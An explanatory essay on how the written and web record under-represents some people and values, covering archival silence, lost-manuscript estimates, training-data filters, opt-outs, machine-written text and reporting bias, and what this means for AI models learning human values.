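Estimates of how much of the web is in English range from 20 to 50 per cent, largely because researchers count different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026. Pimienta (2026), in *A Meta Conversation with AI*, objects that this method ignores sites with versions in several languages, and reports that correcting for them lowers the figure to 22 per cent. His observatory, OBDILCI, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) that 20 per cent of all webpages are in English and 19 per cent in Chinese.

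For language models, English's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of webpages, is more relevant. Its maintainers describe the data, typically after others have filtered it, as a primary source of training text for many models. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found that English accounts for 42 per cent of Common Crawl's pages but only 18 per cent of the world's speakers. They also examined 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training data. Among the datasets with a language label, English alone made up 57 per cent of the volume.

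Common Crawl covers some languages less completely than others. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Turkish made up 1.3 per cent of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Persian 0.7 and Arabic 0.65. OBDILCI's estimates for the whole web are similar for Turkish and Persian, but its estimate for Arabic is 3.65 per cent, more than five times as high. If both sets of figures are roughly right, much of the Arabic writing on the web is missing from the crawl. Common Crawl's language-identification software also recognises only 160 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak.

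Text in a language does not always come from the people who speak it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a large multilingual training set drawn from Common Crawl. The share was 17.8 per cent for Uyghur, 8.3 per cent for Turkmen and 7.8 per cent for Belarusian, compared with 1 per cent for Russian and 0.2 per cent for Chinese. Quirks of the crawl may explain part of the difference. On these figures, a developer who added more Uyghur pages to make a model more representative of Uyghurs would get nearly one in five of them from state media.

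### Few writers, many words

Wikipedia is a small part of the web by volume, but AI developers value it highly. Anyone with an internet connection can edit it, but few people do, and most of them are men. A 2008 survey estimated that about 13 per cent of editors were women. Because the survey relied on volunteers, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw compared its American respondents with a representative survey of the public and reweighted the answers. *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013) reported their higher estimate of 16 per cent. Female editors had apparently been less likely than male editors to answer the survey. The Wikimedia Foundation's survey for 2020 found that about 15 per cent of editors were women.

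Comment sections are similarly lopsided, even where almost everyone is online. Kim and Noh (2025), in *Disproportionate Voices*, analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million users left on Naver News, South Korea's dominant news portal, between 2008 and 2020. The most active tenth of commenters wrote 50 per cent of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15 per cent. The average commenter in the first group therefore wrote about 17 times as many comments as the average commenter in the second. Even if every username belonged to a different person, only about one in eight South Koreans commented there in those years.

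Kim and Noh's data cover only the most-read stories, where commenting was more unequal than elsewhere, so the figure for the whole site may be lower. Using a model trained to detect abuse, they also found that frequent commenters were more likely to write insults and attacks on social groups. This is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn values from comments, and weighting commenters by age and sex would not necessarily correct for it.

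The pattern holds on other platforms. Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users* (2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 2,745 American adults on TikTok, which found that the most active quarter made 98 per cent of the public videos. On Reddit, *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that a few users dominate larger communities more than smaller ones. Some accounts posted around ten million comments a month, so they were certainly automated.

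In a survey of 7,533 adults in late 2025, the British regulator Ofcom found that 49 per cent of those on social media actively post, share or comment (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). The figure was 61 per cent the year before last, although Ofcom changed its method in between and treats the trend as indicative. Since 89 per cent of adult internet users are on social media, fewer than half of British adults online post, share or comment there. The absence of the rest could shift a British estimate by more than 50 percentage points, whereas illiteracy could shift a worldwide one by at most 12.

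Whether silent users bias the record depends on how they differ from those who post. Pew found no significant differences by sex, party or education in who had posted on TikTok, which is somewhat reassuring. Political posts seem less representative. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020-2024* (2025) compared Americans' posting habits with how warmly they felt towards their own party and how coldly towards the other. Fewer people posted about politics in 2024 than in 2020, but the most polarised still posted most. On Twitter, now X, the most frequent political posters were Democrats in 2020 and strong Republicans in 2024. An AI system that treated these posts as public opinion would have greatly overestimated the country's political shift.

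### When absence misleads

A group's absence from the written record causes no error if its members agreed with the people who wrote, as a laundress might have agreed with her employer about charity. History has examples of both agreement and disagreement, and the evidence for both comes largely from what people did.

In England around 1500, people who wrote and people who could not plausibly shared much the same religious values. Nine in ten men could not sign their names, and the clergy and gentry produced most of the devotional writing. Eamon Duffy argued in *The Stripping of the Altars* (1992) that the religion of the educated was not very different from everyone else's. He relied on parish accounts, wills and the churches themselves, which show people of modest means paying for candles, images and prayers for the dead. In the Devon village of Morebath, young men and unmarried women ran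 funds to keep lights burning before the saints. When the government imposed an English prayer book in 1549, the parish apparently paid to equip five men to join the rebellion against it. Duffy's critics reply that he gave too little room to religious dissenters, who had good reason to keep quiet. Even so, the clergy's devotional books are a fairly good guide to what most villagers cherished.

Slavery in the American South shows how the written record can mislead when people who write disagree with people who don't. South Carolina had forbidden anyone to teach enslaved people to write since 1740, so its letters, sermons and newspapers came almost entirely from free people. In 1858 James Henry Hammond, one of the state's senators, told the US Senate that South Carolina's enslaved people were happy and content. Enslaved people made up 57 per cent of the state's population in 1860. If every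 free resident had supported slavery and every enslaved resident had opposed it, a reader of the free residents' writing would have put support at 100 per cent, when the true figure was 43 per cent.

The Civil War provided a check on slaveholders' accounts of slavery, when around half a million enslaved people across the South escaped to the Union side and about 180,000 Black men, most formerly enslaved, served in its army. A careful reader could have guessed earlier that many enslaved people wanted freedom, because the slaveholders' own newspapers regularly advertised rewards for the return of people who had run away.

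## What survives: archives and training corpora

Historians can read the slaveholders' advertisements for runaways because libraries bound the newspapers and kept them. Most writing did not last that long. Archivists use the term "archival silence" for a gap in the surviving record, which the Society of American Archivists traces to the "unintentional or purposeful absence or distortion of documentation". The term covers a diary that was never written, one that a flood ruined and one that an archive rejected.

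### Trouillot and the Haitian Revolution

The idea owes much to the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot. According to Trouillot (1995), in *Silencing the Past*, silences enter history at four moments:

- the making of sources, when some events leave traces and others do not;
- the making of archives, when someone gathers some of the traces and keeps them;
- the making of narratives, when a historian goes back to the archive and picks out a story;
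- the making of history "in the final instance", when people decide in retrospect which stories matter.

These moments overlap in practice, but Trouillot separated them because silences that begin at different moments need different remedies.

Trouillot's main case is the revolution in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony. Enslaved people rose there in August 1791, defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. Most of them could not read or write, and they worked out their political aims largely by fighting for them, so they left few texts, while the colonists left many. Trouillot writes in *An Unthinkable History* that the revolution was "unthinkable even as it happened". In 1790 a colonist named La Barre assured his wife that a revolt was impossible and that he slept with the doors and windows open. When news of the rising reached Paris, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founder of France's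 main antislavery society, told the Assembly that it had to be false because fifty thousand slaves could not have acted together so quickly, they would not have thought of rebelling by themselves, and French troops would have beaten them.

Colonial officials left plenty of documents about the Haitian Revolution, so missing records were not the main problem. In one of their first negotiations with the French, the rebel leaders asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to the whip. These demands are strong evidence of what enslaved people valued. According to Trouillot, most historians of the revolution knew about them but passed over them while looking for royalists or other outsiders who might have incited the slaves to revolt. General histories left out more. The *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History* had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue, and the 1989 bicentenary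 celebrations of the French Revolution almost ignored the colony, although France had lost more men there than at Waterloo.

Trouillot's "unthinkable" is probably too strong a word for the Haitian Revolution. He cites a French novel of 1771 with a future avenger of the New World, and a famous passage in which Raynal and Diderot asked where the new Spartacus was, though he takes both as warnings to Europeans rather than predictions. In *Freedom's Mirror* (2014), the historian Ada Ferrer showed that free and enslaved people in Cuba talked about the revolution constantly while it was happening.

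If Ferrer is right, the silence came mostly from how later writers used the sources, and historians can correct that. They have published a great deal on Haiti since 1995. A training corpus is slower to correct because each retelling of the older account adds to its share of the text. A demand for three garden days that appears in a few specialist books has little influence when thousands of pages of general history omit it.

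### Who decides what to keep

A document's provenance is its history, including who made it, why, and who has held it since. In the nineteenth century, French archivists adopted a rule that the papers of one person or office must stay together, apart from everyone else's, because a document is hard to interpret without the papers around it. A tenant's letter praising the landlord is more likely to be sincere if it was kept among private letters to a sister than among requests for lower rent. Provenance also supplies the known traits, such as class and place, needed to weight a skewed record.

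Appraisal is an archivist's judgement of which records are worth keeping. Hilary Jenkinson of the Public Record Office in London thought archivists should not make that judgement. In *A Manual of Archive Administration* (1922), he argued that old records are trustworthy because an office made and kept them for its own business, with no thought of historians. An archivist who threw out the dull ones would shape the evidence to suit the interests of the day. If records had to be destroyed, he thought the office that created them should choose which.

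T. R. Schellenberg worked at the US National Archives, which faced far more paper than it could store. His *Modern Archives* (1956) told archivists to select records by their value to people outside the office that created them. Records could have evidential value if they showed how the office worked, or informational value for what they contained about people, places and events. The National Archives says it permanently keeps 1 to 3 per cent of federal records.

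Jenkinson was right that archivists who select records have interests, but so do the offices that create them. In 1993, as apartheid was ending, South Africa's National Intelligence Service destroyed about 44 tonnes of its own records within a few months. This was an extreme case of non-ignorable selection, because the agency burned the files for what they contained. Schellenberg's archivists at least had to state their criteria, from which a reader can work out roughly what is missing. But they could still misjudge what later readers would want. In the 1960s and 1970s, historians who turned to the lives of ordinary people often found that nobody had thought the relevant papers worth collecting.

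### Counting lost books

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much writing has been lost. Ecologists have long had a similar problem, because a survey of a forest misses some of the species that live there. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) applied an ecological method for estimating the number of missed species to medieval tales of chivalry and heroism in six languages. They treated each work, such as a particular romance about King Arthur, as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting.

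They found 3,648 manuscripts containing 799 different works. Of these, 326 survive in a single manuscript and 143 in exactly two. Estimates of how many works were lost depend mostly on those last two numbers. It would be surprising for many romances to have vanished completely if nearly every known one survived in ten copies, but when a large number survive in only one, others have probably lost their last copy.

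To see how the estimate follows, suppose first that every work had the same chances, with an average of λ surviving manuscripts each, scattered at random. Under the standard formula for random counts (the Poisson distribution), the number of works with one copy is λ times the number with none, and twice the number with two copies is λ times the number with one. Writing *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂ for the numbers of works with no, one and two surviving copies,

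$$\frac{f_1}{f_0} = \lambda = \frac{2f_2}{f_1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f_0 = \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here λ is 286/326, or 0.88, and *f*₀ is 326²/286, or about 372. Multiplying this by 1 − 1/3,648 to correct for sample size gives 371. Adding the 799 known works gives an original total of about 1,170, of which 68 per cent survive.

Works did not all have the same chances of survival, since some were more famous than others. But unequal chances can only raise the expected number of lost works, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that *f*₁² ≤ 2*f*₀*f*₂ for expected numbers. The estimator, known as Chao1, therefore gives a minimum for the loss, apart from sampling error.

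An extension of the method estimates that someone would have to find about 37,000 more manuscripts before every missing work turned up. This implies that roughly 40,600 once existed and that 9 per cent remain. Book historians had arrived at about 7 per cent for ordinary manuscripts by checking medieval library catalogues against surviving books, so two quite different methods roughly agree.

| Language | Works known | Share of works surviving | Manuscripts known | Share of manuscripts surviving |
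|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 39% | 176 | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49% | 167 | 8% |
| French | 222 | 54% | 1,473 | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77% | 295 | 17% |
| German | 128 | 79% | 1,088 | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 81% | 449 | 19% |

Kestemont and colleagues attribute some of these differences to how evenly scribes spread their effort. French scribes made many copies of a few favourites and very few of most other works, so the same damage from fire and damp wiped out more titles than it did in Irish and Icelandic, where copies were spread more evenly. Chance also played a large part. One Norse text survives partly because somebody used the parchment to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

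The method gives the number of lost works but not their content, which severely limits its use as evidence about values. Suppose that four in five of the surviving works praise loyalty to one's lord. Depending on what the 371 lost works praised, the original share could have been anywhere from 55 to 86 per cent. If we count manuscripts instead, which is closer to counting what people read or heard read, the range is 7 to 98 per cent. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about whether scribes copied loyal romances more often than mocking ones, and the counts alone provide no basis for that assumption.

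The method also doesn't work for letters and diaries, the writing that would reveal most about private life, because they usually exist in one copy. When no work survives in two copies, *f*₂ is zero and the formula gives no estimate. The method leaves out stories that people told aloud and never wrote down, too.

### Training corpora as archives

Developers of language models make choices much like an archivist's but usually keep fewer records. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes the large text collections used in pretraining as informal archives. Their creators appraise and select text, which determines what a model can learn, but they do so with automatic rules and mainly to improve the model's scores. Most of the collections include little or no information about where each text came from.

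OpenAI's influential rule for building WebText, the training corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, was to take web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma", roughly the votes for a post minus the votes against. This was an easy way to find pages that somebody thought worth reading. But a Pew survey in 2016 had found that about two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men and that 64 per cent were under 30. The rule also selected pages by whether readers approved of them, and weighting by age and sex would not correct for that.

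OpenAI never released WebText, so other researchers used the same rule to rebuild it as OpenWebText. That dataset then went into the Pile, which developers used to train many other models. Desai and colleagues point out that developers often copy earlier choices in this way, and that a dataset is hard to withdraw once people have it.

Blocklists are a crude way to filter training data. The creators of C4, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl's April 2019 archive, removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad words", which included terms that gay people, among others, use about their own lives. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in C4 with and without the blocklist. Software identified 447,032 documents in African American Language without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss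 of 37 per cent. The whole collection shrank by about 8 per cent, from 395 million documents to 365 million.

Those counts are rough, because three native speakers who checked samples found features of the language in fewer than half of the documents the software had picked out. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rappers. Much of the genuine material was hip-hop lyrics, and some posts came from companies' social media accounts imitating the style. Deas and colleagues conclude that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a model to reproduce. A developer who restored the missing 37 per cent would get more text, but not necessarily a better idea of how these speakers talk or what they care about.

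### What counts as quality

Many developers also use quality filters, which score a page by its resemblance to text they already consider good. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) describes an early one. The developers trained a simple classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from ordinary web pages. It gave each new page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether the page stayed. The rule in the paper works out to

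$$P(\text{kept}) = (2 - s)^{-9}$$

A page's score determined its probability of inclusion. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42 per cent chance of being kept, one that scored 0.8 had 19 per cent, and one that scored 0.5 had less than 3 per cent. Two communities whose pages differ only slightly in score can therefore end up with very different shares of the corpus.

For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on about 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. The writers were all teenagers producing the same kind of publication, which holds a good deal constant. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban postcodes. Its scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news or the prizes that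 books had won. The study measured language, not values, so it doesn't show whether rural and urban students disagreed about anything. It does show that a filter can reduce a group's presence without any rule that mentions the group.

Filters also favour some adults' websites over others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on text sampled from 10.3 million websites that include a page where the owners describe themselves. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under a GPT-3-style filter eliminated a third of the pages by home inspectors, while keeping only the top tenth retained 38 per cent of those by news correspondents. A filter trained on Wikipedia alone scored composers highly, but pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" were about twice as likely as average to fall in the bottom tenth. If what parents write about raising children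 matters to a picture of human values, removing that tenth could discard a disproportionate share of the relevant evidence.

Some of the study's other results are less damning. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its pages' scores. Topic explained more of the differences in scores than most other traits did. The software that checks whether a page is in English was also biased. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because many Eastern Asian pages mix English with another language.

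The direction of the bias depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that were removed. A list of offensive words removed 4.2 per cent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of those of Western men. A filter based on resemblance to WebText removed 33 per cent for the women and 45 per cent for the men. The study counted the people mentioned on the pages, not the people who wrote them, so the figures are weak evidence of whose views were lost.

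Newer filters often use one language model to choose training text for another. FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, was built by having a model grade about 450,000 web pages for their usefulness in teaching, training a small classifier on the grades, and discarding roughly nine-tenths of an already filtered collection. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.0009 per cent of what remained, compared with 0.18 per cent of RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection. A forum thread about whether to move a dying father into a home would probably not score highly either. Some developers also filter text for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, showed that removing material useful for making biological weapons leaves a model without that knowledge and does little harm to its other abilities.

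Outsiders cannot check any of this for many leading models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention in some of them, including those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, of how the developers filtered harmful text, whereas Schellenberg's archivists would have had to record how they chose what to keep.

### The case for filtering

Most of what filters remove is arguably worth removing. The filtering for RefinedWeb, a widely used collection from 2023, discarded nearly 90 per cent of the original Common Crawl pages, and a large part of that was duplicates, menus and gibberish. In the test by Lucy and colleagues, simple rules removed 40 per cent of pages from sites about online shopping and 19 per cent from sites about law. Deleting a table of shoe sizes loses no evidence about anyone's values. Some people are also glad to have their pages removed, because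 they never agreed to let a company train on them.

Removing spam can make a corpus more representative. An operator who publishes 10,000 near-identical pages is overrepresented, and deleting the copies brings the corpus closer to counting each person equally.

Abuse is a harder case, because people who write it do hold the views they express. A developer who removes it is deliberately making the corpus a less accurate description of humanity. There are decent reasons to do so. Desai and colleagues warn that releasing unfiltered text can lend it authority and help it circulate. But these reasons don't justify a filter that removes one group's harmless writing much more often than another's. Developers can measure these error rates by testing a filter on ordinary text from each group before they use it. The C4 blocklist would probably have failed such a test.

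### Opt-outs

Since 2023 many publishers have opted out of AI training corpora. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to state which automated crawlers may copy the site. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains and found that within a year restrictions had spread to about 5 per cent of all the text in C4 and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

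Whether this biases the record depends on which sites opt out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. By May 2025, 60 per cent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 per cent less than two years earlier. Only 9 per cent of the misinformation sites did. A corpus whose makers respected every request would thus lean further each year towards publishers who want to be copied, and whether publishers want this is related to what they publish. The real effect is smaller than these figures suggest, because some crawlers ignore these requests, older copies of the pages remain in circulation, and several large publishers that block crawlers have sold their text to AI companies.

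Libraries and archives have begun to set terms as well. *Memory Without Origin* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, argues that an institution permanently loses control of a collection once a company has trained a model on it, so it should settle the conditions by contract beforehand. The essay favors systems that look documents up when someone asks a question, since these can cite the source and remove it later. This creates a trade-off for value learning, because archives hold letters and diaries that the web lacks, but the donors agreed to something quite different from training a commercial model. If archives refuse, the corpus will stay as skewed towards recent web pages as it is now.

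### Text that nobody wrote

Language models now write a large share of new web articles. The marketing firm Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, dated from 2020 to May 2025. The machine-written share was negligible before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, passed half in November 2024 and then levelled off. Readers may see a smaller share, because Graphite also found that people wrote 86 per cent of the articles that rank in Google searches. Machine-written text is an older problem in smaller languages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that much of the text in these languages is cheap machine translation of low-quality English pages, so it mainly reflects what someone thought would attract advertising.

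Some of these pages still express a person's view, because the person told the model what to say. The rest add text to the record but don't express anyone's view. Suppose a model trained on the village's 110 texts produces 110 more. If the new texts express each opinion in the same proportion, the historian's estimate stays at 65 per cent, as it did with the second batch of human texts. If they all express the majority's opinion, the estimate rises to 83 per cent.

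Repetition can also erase rare views. A view found in 1 per cent of texts has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random 100, and a model trained on only those 100 cannot recover it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained each of a series of models on the previous one's output and found that the unusual cases disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this happens when machine text replaces human text. When they kept the original data and added the machine's output, the models did not collapse. Developers keep their old crawls, so for the moment dilution seems a more realistic worry than disappearance, although those crawls contain nothing about what people have come to value since.

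Using detectors to remove machine-written pages adds another filter with its own errors. In 2023 Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays that people had written for an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61 per cent of them machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since, but cleaning a corpus with those seven would have removed a lot of human writing because its English was plain.

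## Which matters get written about

Archivists and filters select from existing texts, but much of what people know and care about was never written down because nobody thought it worth recording. People tend to write about the unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted. This distortion, called reporting bias, would remain even if every adult wrote freely and every page survived.

### Grice's maxim of quantity

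Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation cooperate and rely on each other to follow certain maxims. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Reporting bias follows almost directly, because a sentence that repeats what writer and reader both know takes effort to write and tells the reader nothing. It can also mislead, since a reader who expects the writer to follow the maxim will look for a reason why the obvious needed saying. If a landlady writes to her sister that the new lodger has stolen nothing so far, the sister will wonder whether the lodger is dishonest.

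Information theory gives a way to measure this. A statement to which the reader would have assigned probability *p* conveys −log₂ *p* bits of information. If 19 out of 20 bananas are yellow and the other is green, calling one yellow conveys 0.07 bits and calling one green conveys 4.3. A writer with room for only a few adjectives will mention that a banana is green but leave out that it is yellow.

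In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme looked for the effect in Google's phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006.

| More common in text | Count | Less common in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
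| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |
| his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 |

How often something appears in text roughly equals how often it happens multiplied by the chance that someone writes about each occurrence. Americans committed about 17,000 murders in 2006 and took about two million billion breaths. If every murder and breath mentioned on the web had been American, a murder would have been around 500 billion times as likely as a breath to be written about.

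Surprise explains only part of what gets written about. Gordon and Van Durme also proposed that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising, and leave out what is rare but trivial. A report on a forest fire gives the number of people killed and homes destroyed, but seldom the number of chipmunks killed. Hardly anyone writes about a scratch on the left arm, though it may be rarer than a pregnancy.

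### The colour of a banana

Language models learn from text like this, so researchers wanted to know whether the models would take its distortions for facts. Colour was a convenient test because almost anyone can say what colour a banana usually is. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reported that "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of scanned books. If 19 in 20 bananas are yellow, writers must be about 80 times as likely to mention the colour of a green one.

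Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. They also counted phrases in books to see how often the text named each object's colour. The books named a colour in 5.6 per cent of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20 per cent of mentions of things that come in any colour, such as shirts. The researchers then had 14 language models complete sentences like "Most bananas are". For objects with one typical colour, the best model of each type was right between 34 and 43 per cent of the time, while counting phrases in the books gave the right answer 44 per cent of the time. Overall, the models' answers tracked the text more closely than they tracked human judgement.

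Those models were small. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models saw five worked examples first. On the one-colour objects, the accuracy of Google's PaLM rose from 53 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 73 at 62 billion and about 81 at 540 billion, and the largest version of GPT-3 scored about 82 per cent. The smaller models' answers were closer to the phrase counts than to people's judgements, and the reverse was true of the largest models.

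It is not obvious how the large models did this. Liu and colleagues suggested that longer passages may state an object's typical colour, which counts of two- and three-word phrases would miss. The models may also have learned what "most" implies. In either case, the fact was somewhere in the text and a more capable model could find it.

Language models had more trouble with ordinary events than with colours. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested which sentence in a pair models rated as more probable. The models almost always rated a teacher buying a laptop as more probable than a laptop buying a teacher, but they were less consistent in rating a nanny tutoring a boy above a boy tutoring a nanny.

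All of these models are obsolete, and current ones know about bananas, but recent work on images suggests that size alone does not fix every omission. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. A person who posts a photograph writes "at the game today!" and not that 37 people are standing behind a field. In a collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimated that only 0.1 per cent of captions described where one thing was in relation to another. They tested 32 versions of one open model, trained on up to two billion images. Extra scale improved counting, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take an impractical amount of computing. It did not improve the models' ability to judge position or tell before from after.

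Commercial models from 2024 did much better, scoring above 90 per cent on position in most cases. Their developers have not published the training data, so it is hard to say whether size or deliberately collected captions made the difference. Kamath and colleagues did show that asking people for specific information makes them more likely to include it. Under a standard captioning instruction, 2 captions in 100 mentioned what was absent from the picture, compared with 52 when people were asked for absences. Requests for counts and positions brought out little other information, so somebody had to know what information the captions lacked to ask for it.

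### From facts to values

None of these experiments measured values, but the most natural inference from them is that people seldom state a norm that everyone around them shares. Gordon and Van Durme come close to saying so. Their examples of knowledge too basic to write down include the fact that people act to get food or pleasure and to avoid suffering or loss.

Suppose all 1,000 people in the village think that nobody should pollute the well. They have no reason to write about it, and the record contains 110 texts on enclosure and none on the well. A learner that judged how much people care about a subject by how much they write about it would conclude that the villagers care a great deal about enclosure and not at all about clean water.

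Some historical evidence supports this step. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias used old books of manners to trace how European behaviour changed. Medieval writers told adults not to blow their noses on the tablecloth. Later books dropped such advice, partly because adult readers no longer needed it and partly because the subject had become embarrassing. Anyone who counted the warnings would wrongly conclude that Europeans had stopped objecting to the behaviour.

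Elias's sources also show where to look for shared norms. What is obvious depends on the reader, and people explain these norms to those who may not know them, such as children, foreigners and new employees. Children can read in picture books, for example, that they should share their toys. A developer who wanted a model to learn ordinary decency might get more from a small collection of picture books than from a much larger collection of newspaper columns, though this too is an inference.

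It seems to follow that contested norms take up more of the record than shared ones. People write many articles about whether children should have phones at school and few about whether parents should feed their children. Nobody seems to have measured this across many norms by comparing how widely people share each one with how much they write about it. Such a study would be feasible for living populations, because surveys could measure how widely people share each norm.

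Another inference is that people write more about unmet wants than about satisfied ones. Someone with a working tap has little to say about it. But the two tendencies that Gordon and Van Durme described have opposite effects here. People are more likely to mention water because it is valuable, and less likely to because in most rich cities it is entirely expected. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

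### Reviews and news

This bias can be measured in customer reviews. Ratings on Amazon tend to form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009), in *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, asked everyone in an experiment to rate a product, including people who would not otherwise have done so, and the ratings formed a single hump. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. They found that extreme ratings dominated on most of the platforms, and attributed much of this to people being more likely to review extreme experiences.

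Customer reviews only partly support the idea that satisfaction leaves little text. Delighted customers write more reviews than disappointed ones, partly because people mostly buy things they expect to like. The customers missing from the reviews are those who got roughly what they expected, such as a kettle that works.

News is more clearly biased towards bad events. Combs and Slovic (1979) compared the causes of death reported in two American newspapers with the official statistics. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as murder, but the papers carried about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. Readers encourage this bias by clicking more often on negative headlines. Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption*, analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Each additional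 negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent.

Editors also select by distance and by type of disaster. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (Madruga de Brito, Madureira and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to get into Western media. Droughts often get less attention than floods and storms. An AI that treated coverage as a measure of how much a death matters would learn something about Western editors' priorities, but very little about how much the dead mattered to their families.

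In *Human Language Reveals a Universal Positivity Bias*, Dodds and colleagues (2015) found that most common words scored above neutral for happiness in all 24 collections of text they studied, which included newspapers, books, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics. They took roughly 10,000 of the most common words in each of ten languages and had native speakers rate how happy each word made them feel.

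That result rules out any crude claim that people write mainly to complain. But the raters saw each word by itself, so "happy" scored the same in a wedding speech as in "I was never happy again". Many positive words also name things people want and do not have. For example, a prisoner has more reason than a guard to write about freedom. Common words can therefore be mostly pleasant even if the texts they appear in are mostly about what went wrong.

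### Breathing and the universe

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) may seem to show the effect on values directly. It compares ten reward models with the rankings on EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items taken from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Developers train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use them in post-training to score new answers. On EloEverything, about 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices among 7,530 items. The researchers had each model score every item as an answer to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

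| Item | People's rank | Models' average rank | Rank expected from overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 | 350 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 | 650 |
| Breathing | 16.5 | 321 | 800 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 | 1,000 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 | 1,000 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 | 1,150 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 | 1,200 |

Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Christian and colleagues suggest that the low ranks for nature and life may reflect "blindspots in learning value through language". On this reading, people rarely write about how good it is to breathe, so the models never learned that breathing matters.

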